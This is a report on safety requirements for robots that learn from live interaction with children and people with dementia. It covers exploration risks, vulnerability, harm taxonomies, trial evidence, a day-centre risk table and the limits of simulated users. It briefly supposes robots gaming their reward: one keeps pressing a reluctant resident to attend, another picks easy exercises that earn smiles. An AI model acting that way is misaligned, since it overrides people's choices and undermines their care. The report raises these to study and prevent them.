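# Safety requirements for robots that learn from live interaction with children and other vulnerable people

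## What these robots learn from people, and why it is risky

Some robots that teach, coach or physically assist people learn part of their behaviour from the people around them, such as when to give a hint in a lesson, how far to push a patient in an exercise, or how fast to bring a spoon to someone's mouth. Those people are often children, people with dementia, or people who cannot eat or dress without help. These robots make early errors, meaning wrong or unsuitable actions that they take because they have not yet learned enough. The safety problem is how to let a robot learn without its errors harming the person it is supposed to help.

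A nine-year-old sits at a large touchscreen opposite a small humanoid robot that acts as a tutor. The screen shows ten animals, which lose energy and die unless the child drags them to something they eat. The robot can encourage, congratulate, repeat a rule, or point at an animal and move it toward its food. About half a minute in, the child tries to feed an apple to a dragonfly and fails four times in roughly two and a half seconds. The robot must now choose whether to speak.

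*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) records this moment in an English primary school, where the adult supervising the robot had it wait. That robot had already learned from 22 other children. In its first session, with an empty memory, it would have had no basis for choosing between a hint, a kind word and silence.

### The basic terms

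A *state* is the robot's description of the current situation. Here it is a list of 210 numbers, including each animal's energy and the time since the child last touched something. An *action* is one thing the robot can do next, such as sliding the dragonfly toward a fly. This robot has 655 possible actions. A *policy* is the programmed or learned rule a robot uses to choose an action in each state, such as "after three failures with the same animal, show the child what it eats". At its first session, the robot has states and actions but no policy.

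A *reward* is a number that scores what followed an action, such as +1 if the child's next attempt succeeds and −1 if the child gives up. *Reinforcement learning* means trying actions and favouring those that earned a higher reward. For example, the robot gives a hint after some failures, stays silent after others, and shifts toward whichever more often led to a correct feeding. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) sets out the standard mathematics. The robot looks for the policy with the largest expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The robot starts without the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. In the dragonfly scene, those missing probabilities in effect describe how the child will respond, since a hint might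 help one child and annoy another.

The robot can fill the gap by *exploration*, which means trying an action whose effect is uncertain and learning from the result. For example, it might congratulate the child after a failure. A common method, called epsilon-greedy, takes the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random one with probability ε. With ε at 0.1 and thirty actions in a session, the child gets three random actions on average and has about a 4% chance of getting none. Some designers start with a high ε and lower it as the robot learns, which makes sense for the robot's learning but exposes the first child to the most random actions.

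People can also show the robot what to do. In *learning from demonstration*, the robot derives its policy from examples of a person doing the task or operating the robot. For example, a teacher operates a tutoring robot for a few sessions, and the robot copies when she spoke and when she waited. In a *Wizard-of-Oz* set-up, a hidden person operates a robot that appears to act by itself. An adult in the corner might tap "wait" on a tablet while the child thinks the robot chose to keep quiet. In *interactive machine learning*, a person corrects, rewards or demonstrates step by step while the robot works. If the robot proposes to encourage the child and the adult cancels, the robot becomes less likely to propose encouragement in similar moments.

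### When the learning happens

"Learning from people" can refer to three different arrangements, and each puts the early errors on someone different.

*Live learning* means that a robot updates its policy during the session. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), for instance, children tell a robot whether its answers are right or wrong, and the robot changes its policy in real time. The people present are exposed to its early errors and also benefit from any improvement that follows.

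A robot may instead keep one policy for the whole session and update it afterwards. An adult can then review the new policy before the robot uses it with anyone. But if an early policy is poor, the child has a poor tutor for the whole session, and the robot does not improve until the next one.

Engineers can also record people first and train a policy on the recordings later. They can record a human teacher with a child, or a robot under Wizard-of-Oz control. A human makes every decision during the recording, so the first people to interact with the finished robot are the ones exposed to its learning errors. Senft and colleagues also object that the resulting policy is static and takes considerable technical work to change.

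Updating during the session therefore exposes the person present most directly, but the risk depends on more than timing. A robot that updates overnight can still explore during the day to collect data, and one that updates every second can have an adult approve each action. Anyone judging a proposal needs to know when the policy changes and who or what can stop a bad action before it reaches the person.

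### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable person here is someone whose age, disability, illness or dependence makes them less able to understand, refuse or recover from what a robot does. *Distributed agency in HRI* (2024) (HRI means human-robot interaction) describes research with a robot in a residential home for people with severe dementia. The researchers controlled the robot remotely, stayed present with care staff so that someone could intervene, and let only the residents start physical contact. They did not ask residents questions, because having to make decisions easily overwhelms people with dementia. A request for feedback that a student volunteer would barely notice could therefore have distressed a resident.

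Group membership is a reasonable starting point for judging who is vulnerable. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) identifies children, care-home residents and older adults seeking assistance as the people most likely to become dependent on a robot and least able to refuse or cope with its withdrawal.

A diagnosis alone is a poor guide to a person's vulnerability. The bioethicist Florencia Luna argues for "layers, not labels", meaning that a person is vulnerable with respect to something, in relation to someone, under certain conditions. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, a case study of psychiatric inpatients who had been excluded from genetic research, applies this idea to ethics committees. Layers can come, go and overlap, so a committee that works from a checklist of groups may miss how the layers combine in a particular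 project. For example, a man with a weak arm after a stroke may be able to argue with a robot that gives bad advice but unable to pull away from one that is moving his arm.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, apply the same idea to chatbots, and most of their analysis also applies to robots. They would assess the person's condition, the content of the exchange, the pattern forming in the relationship, and the technical and institutional setting. They also keep the list of vulnerable groups. Being a minor, for example, should raise the level of protection from the start, because the most important harm, to what a child comes to expect of relationships, may never show in the interaction. They use the term *pathogenic vulnerability* for vulnerability that a protective measure itself creates or worsens. An example would be a companion robot that a care home introduces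 to reduce loneliness, but that then leads to fewer human visits. A person's vulnerability can change over the months in which a robot visits them, so a single assessment at enrolment is not enough.

### Why learn from the person at all

The main reason for live learning is that people differ and need different responses. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot's ability to learn a different policy for each user as one of the chief advantages of reinforcement learning. They also note that needs and preferences shift over time, which makes hand-written rules laborious to maintain. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Responsible Personalisation* that a robot built for an "average" user can interact fluently and still fail to account for an individual's needs or abilities. That failure is likely to be worst for disabled people and people with dementia, who often differ greatly from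 the average.

Andriella and colleagues also conclude that personalised behaviour can be more effective, and more harmful, from a robot than from a screen, because people find a physical body harder to ignore and more readily read intention or care into it. They cite an experiment in which a physically present, personalised robot tutor produced larger learning gains than the same kind of tutoring from a voice or a virtual character, though the evidence on trust is more mixed.

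This is a strong argument for fitting the robot to the person, but a weaker one for having it learn during live interaction. A carer can also fit the robot to the person by setting its voice and pace by hand, which requires no exploratory actions, although Andriella and colleagues warn that such settings take effort and put people without technical confidence at a disadvantage. Live learning is easier to justify when nobody can specify in advance what the person needs, as is probably true of when to give a hint. Even then, the evidence is thin. Senft and colleagues concede that a hand-designed policy, or even a random one, might have done at least as well as the policy their robot learned.

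### Four requirements, and the conflict between them

Senft and colleagues set three requirements for a robot that learns social behaviour with people:

1. It must behave acceptably at all times, from the very start of learning. They define acceptable as "socially and physically safe", and accept that the behaviour will not always be ideal.
2. It must learn quickly, because gathering data from interactions with people is slow and costly.
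3. People who are not roboticists must be able to teach it, in a way that fits their normal routine.

Later work on a robot that leads people with mild dementia through cognitive exercises adds a fourth: the robot must lessen the therapist's workload.

The first requirement conflicts with trial and error almost by definition, because reinforcement learning finds out that an action is bad by taking it and receiving a low reward. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, noted that factory robots learning this way have to perform undesirable actions as well as desirable ones, so they can break safety requirements while they learn. Mistakes in a simulator do no harm because the program can be reset, but a robot can't undo what it does to a child. Senft and colleagues argue that interaction with a robot almost always needs some trust, and that when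 poor behaviour destroys that trust, the interaction breaks down and often cannot recover. The robot may then never get to use what it learned from the mistake.

Trial and error is also slow. The animal game has four rounds, each typically lasting three minutes at most. A robot that acted every ten seconds for twelve minutes could try at most 72 of its 655 actions, once each, and would still not know how any of them works in a different state. Practice on a simulated user (a computer model of a person's responses) would help if the model were good, but Senft and colleagues doubt that simulators capture how unpredictable people are.

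The requirement is only that behaviour be acceptable, so a robot can still explore if it chooses only among actions that do no harm even when mistimed, such as giving a hint now or in five seconds. People have to supply the list of harmless actions, because the robot cannot discover it by trial without breaking the requirement. They can do this through demonstrations, through an adult who can cancel each action (as in the school study), or through an action filter, a fixed check outside the learned policy that blocks actions judged unsafe. Doing nothing is not always harmless either, because staying silent while a child fails for the tenth time is also an early error.

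The fourth requirement is in tension with the most obvious solution, which is to have an adult vet every action. Vetting gives strong protection from the first minute, but it takes work, which in a clinic falls to the therapist.

Learning also makes a robot harder to approve. Conventional safety assessment, as Eder and colleagues describe it, assumes that the system is in its final form before use and that assessors can foresee the conditions it will meet. Neither assumption holds for a robot whose policy keeps changing as it learns. Eder and colleagues suggest moving part of the assessment to run time, with monitors that check the robot's behaviour against fixed safety requirements.

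### How researchers now define the field

Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) name and define this area in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, a position paper that came out of three workshops and that they say is not a survey. Senft is also one of its nineteen authors, so it is not an independent check on the requirements above. They set four minimal conditions: at least one robot interacts with at least one human, the robot gets better at a task because of the interaction, the human influences what the robot does, and the robot influences what the human does in return. They argue against training robots in isolation on recordings.

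People teach these robots in four main ways: demonstrating, correcting, evaluating (marking an action good or bad) and ranking several attempts. Evaluation is simple to give, which makes it tempting to use with children and tired patients. But it gives the robot the least information about what to do instead, and two people, or one person whose attention wanders, may mark similar actions differently.

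Baraka and colleagues name two main sources of unsafe behaviour: learning algorithms without safety boundaries, and people who give the robot dangerous teaching signals, by mistake or on purpose. They urge their own field to concentrate on the signals because other fields already work on the algorithms. They want a safety "ground truth" that stops a dangerous action even when a user has asked for it. This matters a good deal when the teacher is also the vulnerable person, since a child, for example, may reward a robot for shouting because it is funny.

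Their definition requires only one human, but the animal game involved two, the adult who taught the robot and the child who was affected by what it learned. This arrangement protects the child only if the adult notices trouble in time, and a distressed child does not always show it. It also makes responsibility harder to assign. Baraka and colleagues point out that engineers and teachers can both put harmful behaviour into a robot, and that harm can also come from a mismatch between a sound design and sound teaching. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, had already traced the difficulty to learning itself. A robot learns successfully only if certain background assumptions about its world are true, and those assumptions are conjectures, which limits how well anyone can predict or control what the robot does around people.

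According to Baraka and colleagues, researchers have developed and tested most of these systems in laboratories. A school or care home that adopts one will be among the first to see how it behaves over months of ordinary use.

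## Listing the harms an early error can cause

Before the first session, a planner can list the mistakes the robot might make and how each would affect the person. The simplest way is to go through the robot's actions and ask what happens if it does each one at the wrong moment, too often, or not at all. The answer depends on the person. A hint that comes ten seconds late does little harm to a confident ten-year-old, but a woman with dementia may take the delay as proof that she has failed again.

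*Social Errors in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Tian and Oviatt, reviews several ways of classifying robot errors. Under one scheme, an error is benign if the harm it causes is comparable to the benefit of the service, and catastrophic if the harm is at least ten times greater. Another classifies errors by whether the robot can still reach its goal, alone or with help. Tian and Oviatt themselves separate performance errors, such as missing a spoken command, from social errors, such as interrupting someone. These schemes help a planner think of errors, but they mostly describe damage to the task or to the user's opinion of the robot. A robot can recover from an error, finish the exercise and still leave the person in tears. A harm list therefore also has to record who is most exposed, how the harm would show in that person, and whether anyone could reverse it.

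### Six kinds of harm

A robot can cause physical injury without touching anyone. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, interviewed people at a nursing home about a planned robot that would walk residents to their therapy sessions. Every group feared falls, because a resident might trip, bump into something or feel dizzy on the way. Frail older people are most at risk, and some never fully recover from a fall. An injury is usually visible, but a person with dementia may forget a knock before anyone asks about it.

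A loud voice, a sudden movement or not knowing what the robot will do next can cause fright and distress. Autistic children and people with dementia are especially at risk, and many of them cannot easily say that they are afraid. *Intensive Interaction for children and young people* (2026), the protocol of a trial that involves no robots, lists signs that parents and staff report in children with profound learning disabilities: distress that is out of character for that child, less communication than usual, worse sleep, and new or worsening difficult behaviour. Several of these signs may appear only at home, hours after the session. The distress usually passes, but a frightened child may refuse to come back.

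Frustration affects anyone who wants something from the robot and can't get it, and is worst for people who have no other way to get it. People show it by raising their voices, trying repeatedly or giving up, and it tends to end when the error does.

Loss of trust shows as hesitation, refusal, or looking to an adult before doing what the robot asks. It takes longer to repair than frustration, and it can spread from the robot to the therapist who brought it, which harms a patient much more than losing the robot as an exercise partner.

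Wrong teaching means the person learns something false or picks up a bad habit. Young children and people with memory problems are most at risk because they are least able to check what the robot tells them. The mistake may not show during the session, since a child looks the same whether the answer they believe is right or wrong. A teacher can't correct the mistake until they find it.

A setback in therapy means that the person gets worse, or loses weeks that a better treatment could have used. *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* (2024), a review, describes a randomised trial with 20 autistic children aged roughly one and a half to three. Some improved with the robot and some got worse, and the investigators concluded that such systems may not suit every young autistic child. *Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in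 improving joint attention* (2023) summarises another trial, in which 36 autistic children received rhythm games, robot sessions or their usual care. Joint attention, the ability to share a focus of interest with another person, improved in the rhythm and usual-care groups but not in the robot group. The games differed between the groups, so the trial cannot show that the robot caused the difference. Even so, a setback may look like this in practice, with nothing alarming in any session but no progress by the end. Detecting it would require testing the person before and after the course, and a toddler or a person whose dementia is advancing cannot recover the lost weeks.

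### A robot that failed three times in a row

Frustration is the easiest of these harms to produce safely in an experiment. Parreira, Rocha and colleagues (2026) did so in *Calling for Backup* with 59 children aged 8 to 10, nearly all Portuguese. Each child chatted in a classroom with Simon, a simple talking robot operated by a hidden person, and watched six short videos. The child then rated Simon from 1 to 5 on five questions about how well it could talk with them, how much they trusted it, how pleasant it was, and whether they would like to talk to it again and to be its friend.

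Simon then asked which videos the child had liked most and least. With 30 of the children, it moved on to the next question before the child had finished answering. Finally, it told the child to ask it to call the researcher. Simon answered "Sorry I do not understand" to the first three requests and obeyed the fourth. The failures took an average of 36 seconds in a procedure of about seven minutes. The child then rated the robot again.

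The interruptions caused almost no visible reaction. Of the 25 interrupted children whose recordings were usable, 21 dropped their answer and took up the new question. Parreira and colleagues suggest that the children mostly didn't notice or didn't mind. The children may also have been giving way to the robot, as they often do with adults. Either way, a robot learning from their reactions would have had no signal to stop interrupting.

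The repeated failures first confused the children and then increasingly frustrated them, and frustration was the dominant emotion after the third failure. The children repeated the request, simplified it, spoke more slowly or more sharply, and in some cases added "please". They also took longer to respond as the failures mounted. Fifteen children kept engaging with the robot, which was the most common pattern. Others ignored it for a while, stood up or went looking for the researcher. Some began to disengage after the first failure, and some gave up before the third. Adults in an earlier experiment with the same procedure also went from confusion to frustration, but they mostly gave up only after the third failure and did not look for the researcher.

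The ratings did not change measurably on any of the five questions, and they changed no differently for the interrupted children than for the others. Parreira and colleagues conclude that children's opinion of a robot is resilient, and they advise designers to let minor errors pass without elaborate apology. The evidence for resilience is weaker than the evidence about behaviour. Every child experienced Simon failing to understand them, including those who gave up before the third failure, so there was no error-free group for comparison. The second rating also came after those failures, which could have hidden any small effect of the interruptions. In addition, the robot eventually did what the child asked.

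Parreira and colleagues see the search for an adult as a sign of competence, since the child's goal was to fetch the researcher and the robot was a faulty tool for that. That seems right, but looking for an adult only protects a child who can get up, knows that an adult is nearby and feels allowed to leave. Asking the robot for help is not a substitute. In a building-block task that Serholt (2017) describes in *Child–Robot Interaction in Education*, children asked a human instructor for help 1.69 times on average and never asked a robot instructor.

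### Why a longer study found more trouble

In a 2023 experiment, the humanoid robot NAO made a mistake during a computational-thinking task with 72 children aged 7 to 10. Again, the researchers detected no effect on how much the children liked or trusted the robot. They also detected no effect on what the children told it about themselves, whether they followed its recommendations, or how well they did the task. They acknowledge limits in how they staged the error. If the result is right, an early error may do little harm to trust, but a child who keeps following the robot after one mistake may also follow it when it next teaches something wrong.

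*Breakdowns in children's interactions with a robotic tutor* (Serholt, 2018) describes a robot tutor that spent three and a half months in a Swedish elementary school, where it helped children with map reading and a game about sustainable development. Serholt analysed over 14 hours of video of six pupils and found 41 breakdowns, about one every 20 minutes. A breakdown was a moment when a child became upset, stopped doing anything, drifted off task or asked the researcher for help.

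Some breakdowns began when the robot explained the task badly and could not tell that the child had misunderstood. In others, the robot's help contradicted the correct solution. It pointed the wrong way, repeated the same advice, or made a child doubt what they were doing by questioning it. The touch-sensitive table often failed to register correct answers, and the robot then added to the confusion by giving more hints instead of praise. The children eventually learned to keep pressing even when their answers were wrong, which nobody had intended to teach them.

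During breakdowns, children working alone tended to become frustrated or call the researcher, while pairs more often made fun of the robot. Serholt concluded that the sessions could not have gone ahead without a researcher in the room. *Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction* (Serholt, Pareto and colleagues, 2020), a study of a robot that children teach, mentions a follow-up in which children still remembered such breakdowns three years later. This suggests that the breakdowns mattered to the children, though it does not show that they were harmed.

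These findings conflict less than they seem to. The two experiments found no change in what children said about the robot, whereas Serholt looked at what children did, and the children who met Simon also became frustrated. The errors also had different effects. Simon's failures delayed the researcher by half a minute, but the tutor's bad advice interfered with the child's own work and could make a capable child feel wrong.

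The harm probably also depends on time, since children may forgive each error and still grow less comfortable as the errors add up. Parreira and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which only 20% of children were annoyed by a robot's errors, while the rest accepted that it was "still learning". In the same study, more speech-recognition errors were associated with less comfort and with finding the robot less attractive.

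Serholt's count comes from six pupils and a deliberate search for problems, with no human tutor for comparison. Despite these weaknesses, it is the better guide for a robot that learns over weeks, because a poor policy repeats the same kind of mistake until the robot has learned enough to change it. That pattern is closer to the robot tutor's repeated bad advice than to a single staged failure. None of these studies observed errors caused by live learning.

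### Fear and withdrawal

Autistic children may be afraid before the robot has made any error. McGregor, von dem Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Autistic Children's Participation in Research Studies*, cite an earlier robot study in which 87.5% of the autistic children withdrew. With a gradual introduction to the robot before the experiment, 10.5% withdrew. McGregor and colleagues prepared the families in their own study with an illustrated story about the visit, but three children from the 14 families still decided not to take part, one on the morning of the visit and two on arrival. Ten met the robot, and their parents mostly rated them as comfortable. One child found its voice a bit loud, and another found the way its gaze followed them "a little bit creepy". Several parents had expected the unfamiliar room to be harder for their child than the robot.

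McGregor and colleagues also note that autistic adults and teachers see a robot's predictability as part of its appeal. Live learning makes a robot less predictable, since a robot that explores will sometimes do something new for no reason the child can see. A familiarisation session with a fixed routine does not prepare a child for this.

Published results may understate fear because frightened children are often left out of the analysis. *Evaluating the Utility of Varied Technological Agents to Elicit Social Attention* reports on 14 autistic children who finished and mentions another who could not because the set-up was frightening. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* (2019), a review of randomised trials, notes that one trial excluded six additional children who had refused the tasks. For *Sequencing Matters*, an experiment with 11 autistic children, the researchers asked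 the therapist beforehand whether anything, such as a fear of robots, made a child unsuitable. This was considerate, but it makes the results weak evidence about children who fear robots. The same limitation applies to *Smiles as a Signal of Prosocial Behaviors Toward the Robot*, a rare study of a staged error with autistic children, in which a robot fell over in front of six of them. None of the six had expressed any concern about meeting a robot.

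Whether a trial reports harm depends heavily on what its staff count as harm. *Enhancing Communication in Minimally Verbal Autistic Children* (2025) reports that all 37 children completed 12 sessions, some with a NAO robot and some with ordinary therapy, and that the therapists recorded no adverse events or signs of discomfort. This is unusual for children who speak very little. *Using music to assist language learning in autistic children* (2024) describes a trial without robots in which some disturbed behaviour occurred in every session. The researchers therefore added a category, "unintended effects", for distress beyond what was normal for that child, and asked parents to judge it. They also recorded no adverse events, but three sessions stopped because the child was distressed.

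The small sample makes the absence of harm even less reassuring. If each person has a probability p of being harmed, the chance of seeing no harm in n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 37 people, that chance stays above 5% for any p up to about 8%. A trial with no harm among 37 children is therefore compatible with harm to one child in thirteen. Only some of the 37 used the robot, so the harm rate the trial can't rule out for the robot is higher still.

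The evidence on people with dementia is thinner. *Effects of the Level of Interactivity of a Social Robot* (2020) describes an experiment with so many sessions lost to dropout that the researchers had to abandon their planned within-person comparison. They kept a facilitator present throughout, partly because people with severe dementia might mistake the animal-like robot for a real animal. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* (2026) reports no adverse events caused by the robot. But the median rating for collisions with it was 3 in the short-stay unit, against 1 in the dementia unit, so some people seem to have bumped into it without anyone counting this as an adverse event.

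### How often trials look for harm

Researchers who run trials with autistic children usually do not report whether they looked for harms. *Maximizing the Quality and Reporting Standards of Autism Intervention Science* (LaPoint, Brito Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 289 reports on non-drug treatments for young autistic children. Only 10% of the reports mentioned adverse events, and only eight described how the researchers had monitored for them. The review covered all kinds of non-drug treatment, so the rates for robot trials alone could be higher or lower.

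Some of the missing information is in the reasons participants gave for leaving. In a separate check of 150 reports, only 11 mentioned adverse events, but 54 gave reasons for withdrawal. In 10 of those 54, the reasons amounted to adverse events that nobody had labelled as such, and in another 12 they were too vague to classify. Planners reading earlier trials should therefore check the participant numbers and footnotes as well as the paragraph on safety.

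Studies outside autism research also often fail to monitor or report harms. *Invisible Harms, Visible Benefits* (2026) covers 309 randomised trials of physical activity for people with neurodevelopmental disorders, most of which had no advance plan for monitoring harms. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* (2026) found that 8 of 37 studies with young people reported adverse-event outcomes. Two relied on participants to come forward if they felt distressed, which would work poorly for a child who does not speak.

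### What carers and communities fear

Since trials provide so little information, interviews are a useful source for the list, though they record what people expect rather than what has happened. The 23 residents, staff, relatives and bystanders who spoke to Zhong and Schmiedel raised several risks that an engineer could easily miss. A robot that overtakes a resident in a corridor without warning could frighten them into a fall, so residents wanted it to pass on their left, adjust its speed and give a signal. A caregiver warned that quick, frantic reactions from the robot would overwhelm people. Staff and relatives worried that it would bring up health or family matters where others could hear.

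A learning robot could easily worsen the conflict between encouraging residents and respecting their choices. Staff and relatives wanted the robot to encourage a reluctant resident to go to therapy, but everyone agreed that the resident must have the final say. Therapists said that they usually try at least twice, then judge from small cues whether to go on. A robot that is rewarded each time a resident attends may learn to keep pushing. Residents may not object clearly, either. One preferred to walk back alone so as not to "burden" the robot.

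Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns the Robot*, held workshops about robots that coach people in wellbeing. The 22 participants were science festival visitors, women in computer science and humanities researchers, not people chosen as patients or carers. They worried more about emotional harm than physical harm. Some feared that users would grow attached to a robot that could not return the affection, or would tell it too much. One described the disappointment of having to explain yourself again to a robot that had supported you. Users of a learning robot could face this after a reset or a software update. Axelsson and colleagues add that ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, does not appear to cover psychological and emotional safety. A robot could therefore meet the standard and still cause most of the harms in this section.

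### A worked example: a memory-exercise coach

Suppose a day centre wants to try a small tabletop robot that leads people with mild dementia through picture-matching exercises on a tablet. It speaks and moves its arms but does not touch anyone. During the sessions it learns when to give a hint, when to make the exercise harder and when to encourage the person. Each person has two 20-minute sessions a week for ten weeks, with a therapist in the room.

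In the table, low severity means the harm is over by the end of the session, medium means it lasts longer or someone has to put it right, and high means it may be permanent or need medical care. Likelihood is the chance of the harm happening to one person over the ten weeks without the countermeasure. All the entries are judgements for this invented case, and the centre's therapists, the participants and their families should challenge them.

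| Early error | Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Sign | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swings an arm as the person leans in or stands up | Injury from a knock or fall | High | Rare | Flinching, grabbing the table, pain or a bruise later | Slow arm movements that learning cannot change; robot out of reach; chair with armrests |
| Speaks suddenly after a long silence | Fright | Medium | Possible | Freezing, crying, pushing the tablet away, a restless evening | Volume limit; a soft light before speech; first meeting with the robot switched off |
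| Mishears the answer several times | Frustration | Low | Likely | Louder repeats, sighing, turning to the therapist | Switch to touch answers after two failures; therapist steps in after a third |
| Makes the exercise harder too soon | Sense of failure, refusal to return | Medium | Likely | A run of mistakes, "I'm no good at this", a missed session | At most one step up per session; automatic step down after two mistakes |
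| Calls a right answer wrong | Wrong teaching, self-doubt | Medium | Possible | Often none; the person may change a right answer | Fixed answer key outside the learned policy; therapist checks the log each day |
| Mentions a dead husband or an illness in front of others | Loss of trust in the robot and the staff | Medium | Possible | Short answers, silence, complaints to family | Only topics that the person has approved |
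| Keeps encouraging someone who wants to stop | Distress, loss of control | Medium | Possible | Looking at the door, agreeing without taking part | One clear refusal ends the session; no reward for session length |
| Learns to choose easy exercises because they earn smiles | Setback in therapy | High | Possible | None in the session; falling scores on a separate test | Therapist tests every two weeks with tasks the robot never uses |

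The severity column helps designers decide what the robot should be allowed to learn. They can set arm speed in advance, because the robot doesn't need to learn it and one bad trial could injure someone. Hint timing is a better candidate for learning, because a mistake usually causes only brief frustration. The sign column shows which harms a therapist would miss by only watching the session. A therapist can see a fright as it happens, but will find a wrong correction only in the log and a setback only in the test scores.

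The centre should revise the table as it gains experience, but a few early sessions without harm are only weak evidence of safety. If the first ten people finish without a fright, the true rate could still be as high as about one in four, by the same calculation used for the 37 children. The entry for fright should stay at "possible" until many more people have used the robot.

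## Deciding what the robot can learn before it meets the person

The day centre's memory coach will make fewer early errors with its first participant if it has already learned part of the job elsewhere. Planners can use five main substitutes for live training with a vulnerable person, alone or together.

| Substitute | What the robot can learn from it | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
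| Simulated user | Which actions tend to work, over thousands of trials | Any reaction that is not in the model | Building the model and checking it against real people |
| Recordings of professionals at work | What help a skilled person gives, and roughly when | How people react to a robot instead of a human | The professional's time, and labelling the recordings |
| A second robot that plays the person | Whether the software, sensors and controls work together | Any reaction nobody programmed | A second robot and its script |
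| Healthy adults | Whether instructions are clear and movements safe | Memory loss, slow understanding, fear, difficulty objecting | Recruitment, payment and staff time |
| A staged room | Moving, touching and recovering from physical mistakes | People who are ill, frightened or dependent | Space, equipment and damaged robots |

Simulated users are the most tempting substitute, because they are always available and nobody can hurt them. They are also the most disputed.

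### The case against simulated users

Senft and colleagues concluded in 2019 that simulation is often not an option for a robot that deals with people, because they doubted that simulators capture how unpredictable people are. A simulated person with dementia shows what can go wrong. Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues wanted to train a robot caregiver but had little data on how people with dementia behave during daily tasks, so they invented a person who goes shopping and can be forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged (*Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, 2025). The simulation picks the person's state at each step using a table of probabilities, and GPT-4o, a language model (a program that generates text), turns that state into words and gestures.

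Yuan and colleagues chose the probabilities themselves, guided by qualitative observations in earlier studies. When the simulated person is confused, the confusion has a 60% chance of continuing if the robot gives a hint phrased as a question, and a 5% chance if it gives a direct instruction. Neither kind of help directly affects anger. A robot that practises on this simulated person can therefore learn that direct instructions clear up confusion, but not that some people resent being told what to do. The language model makes the conversation sound natural but doesn't add that reaction.

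Language models can also simulate the whole person without relying on a table. Senft and colleagues wrote before this was practical, so their objection needs testing against newer work.

### Do language models make better simulated people?

The largest direct comparison suggests that simulated users are too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 adults and 31 language-model simulators play airline or shop customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same automated customer-service agent. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. The simulators also gave more information at the start and complained less when things went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators.

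More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Zhou and colleagues also instructed one model to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

These were adults acting a part, so the percentages don't carry over to children or patients. The direction of the error is still worrying, because a robot that practices on a simulated child who stays cheerful after the tenth useless hint learns that useless hints do no harm. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also cites evidence that tests with simulated users estimate performance poorly and obscure differences between demographic groups. A robot could therefore do well on average in such a test and still do badly with the few people who most need protection.

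Simulated children also know too much. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines language models that play primary-school pupils so that teachers can practise on them. Each pupil has a profile of what they know and misunderstand. The researchers selected 130 conversations in which the model had departed from the profile at least once. In 37% to 67% of the departures, depending on the lesson, the pupil showed knowledge or methods they were not supposed to have.

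They then recreated situations that had caused such a leak. In a subtraction lesson, the original model leaked again 62% of the time when given only the teacher's last question, and 70% to 90% of the time when also given the earlier conversation. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a tutoring robot, which needs a simulated pupil who stays consistent through a whole conversation. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty to these models being unable to "unknow" an expert method when told to act like a novice. More capable models generally leaked less, so the failure rates may fall, but extra reasoning did not reliably help.

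Simulated students can also lack emotional reactions. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) describes interviews with teachers who had tutored simulated students and found them uniformly articulate and emotionally unresponsive. A robot needs those reactions to learn when a child has had enough. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) finds hardly any work that thoroughly compares simulated students with real ones, so few researchers have checked for such gaps.

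### Simulators fitted to real people

The evidence is better for simulators trained on records of real behaviour. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several copies of a chat assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised on, and asked 283 people to compare them. People preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing language model to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The figure was 58% for the assistant trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages.

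Suh and colleagues measured whether practice on the simulator helps with real people, which is what matters to a planner. In a separate automated test, the fitted simulator's advantage over a role-played one was largest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, with no clear difference in mathematics or coding. Deciding when to encourage a discouraged child is much closer to the open-ended tasks, so a role-played child might be a poor way to teach the robot tact, even if it is adequate for checking the robot's arithmetic.

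In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a separate simulator for each of 60 real students of chess, English or mathematics. They first trained a model on records from many students, then adapted it to each student's own records. In chess, the simulators predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for a language model told to role-play that student. Expert players also rated a chess tutor trained on one of these simulators higher than a tutor trained on the role-playing model.

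This is the strongest recent case for simulation, but it has two weaknesses for this report. First, Yang and colleagues measured a simulated student's response to teaching by how often it moved to the correct answer after guidance, and did not compare this with what the real student did next. A simulator can therefore score well by always taking good advice, even though real pupils do not always take it.

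The other weakness is the amount of data required. The researchers needed 7,800 records from 200 learners to build the English simulators, then about 73 more to adapt them to one person. Online learning sites collect such records during normal use, but a day centre with 20 members does not have them. To build a simulator this way, the centre would first have to record many of the people it hoped to spare.

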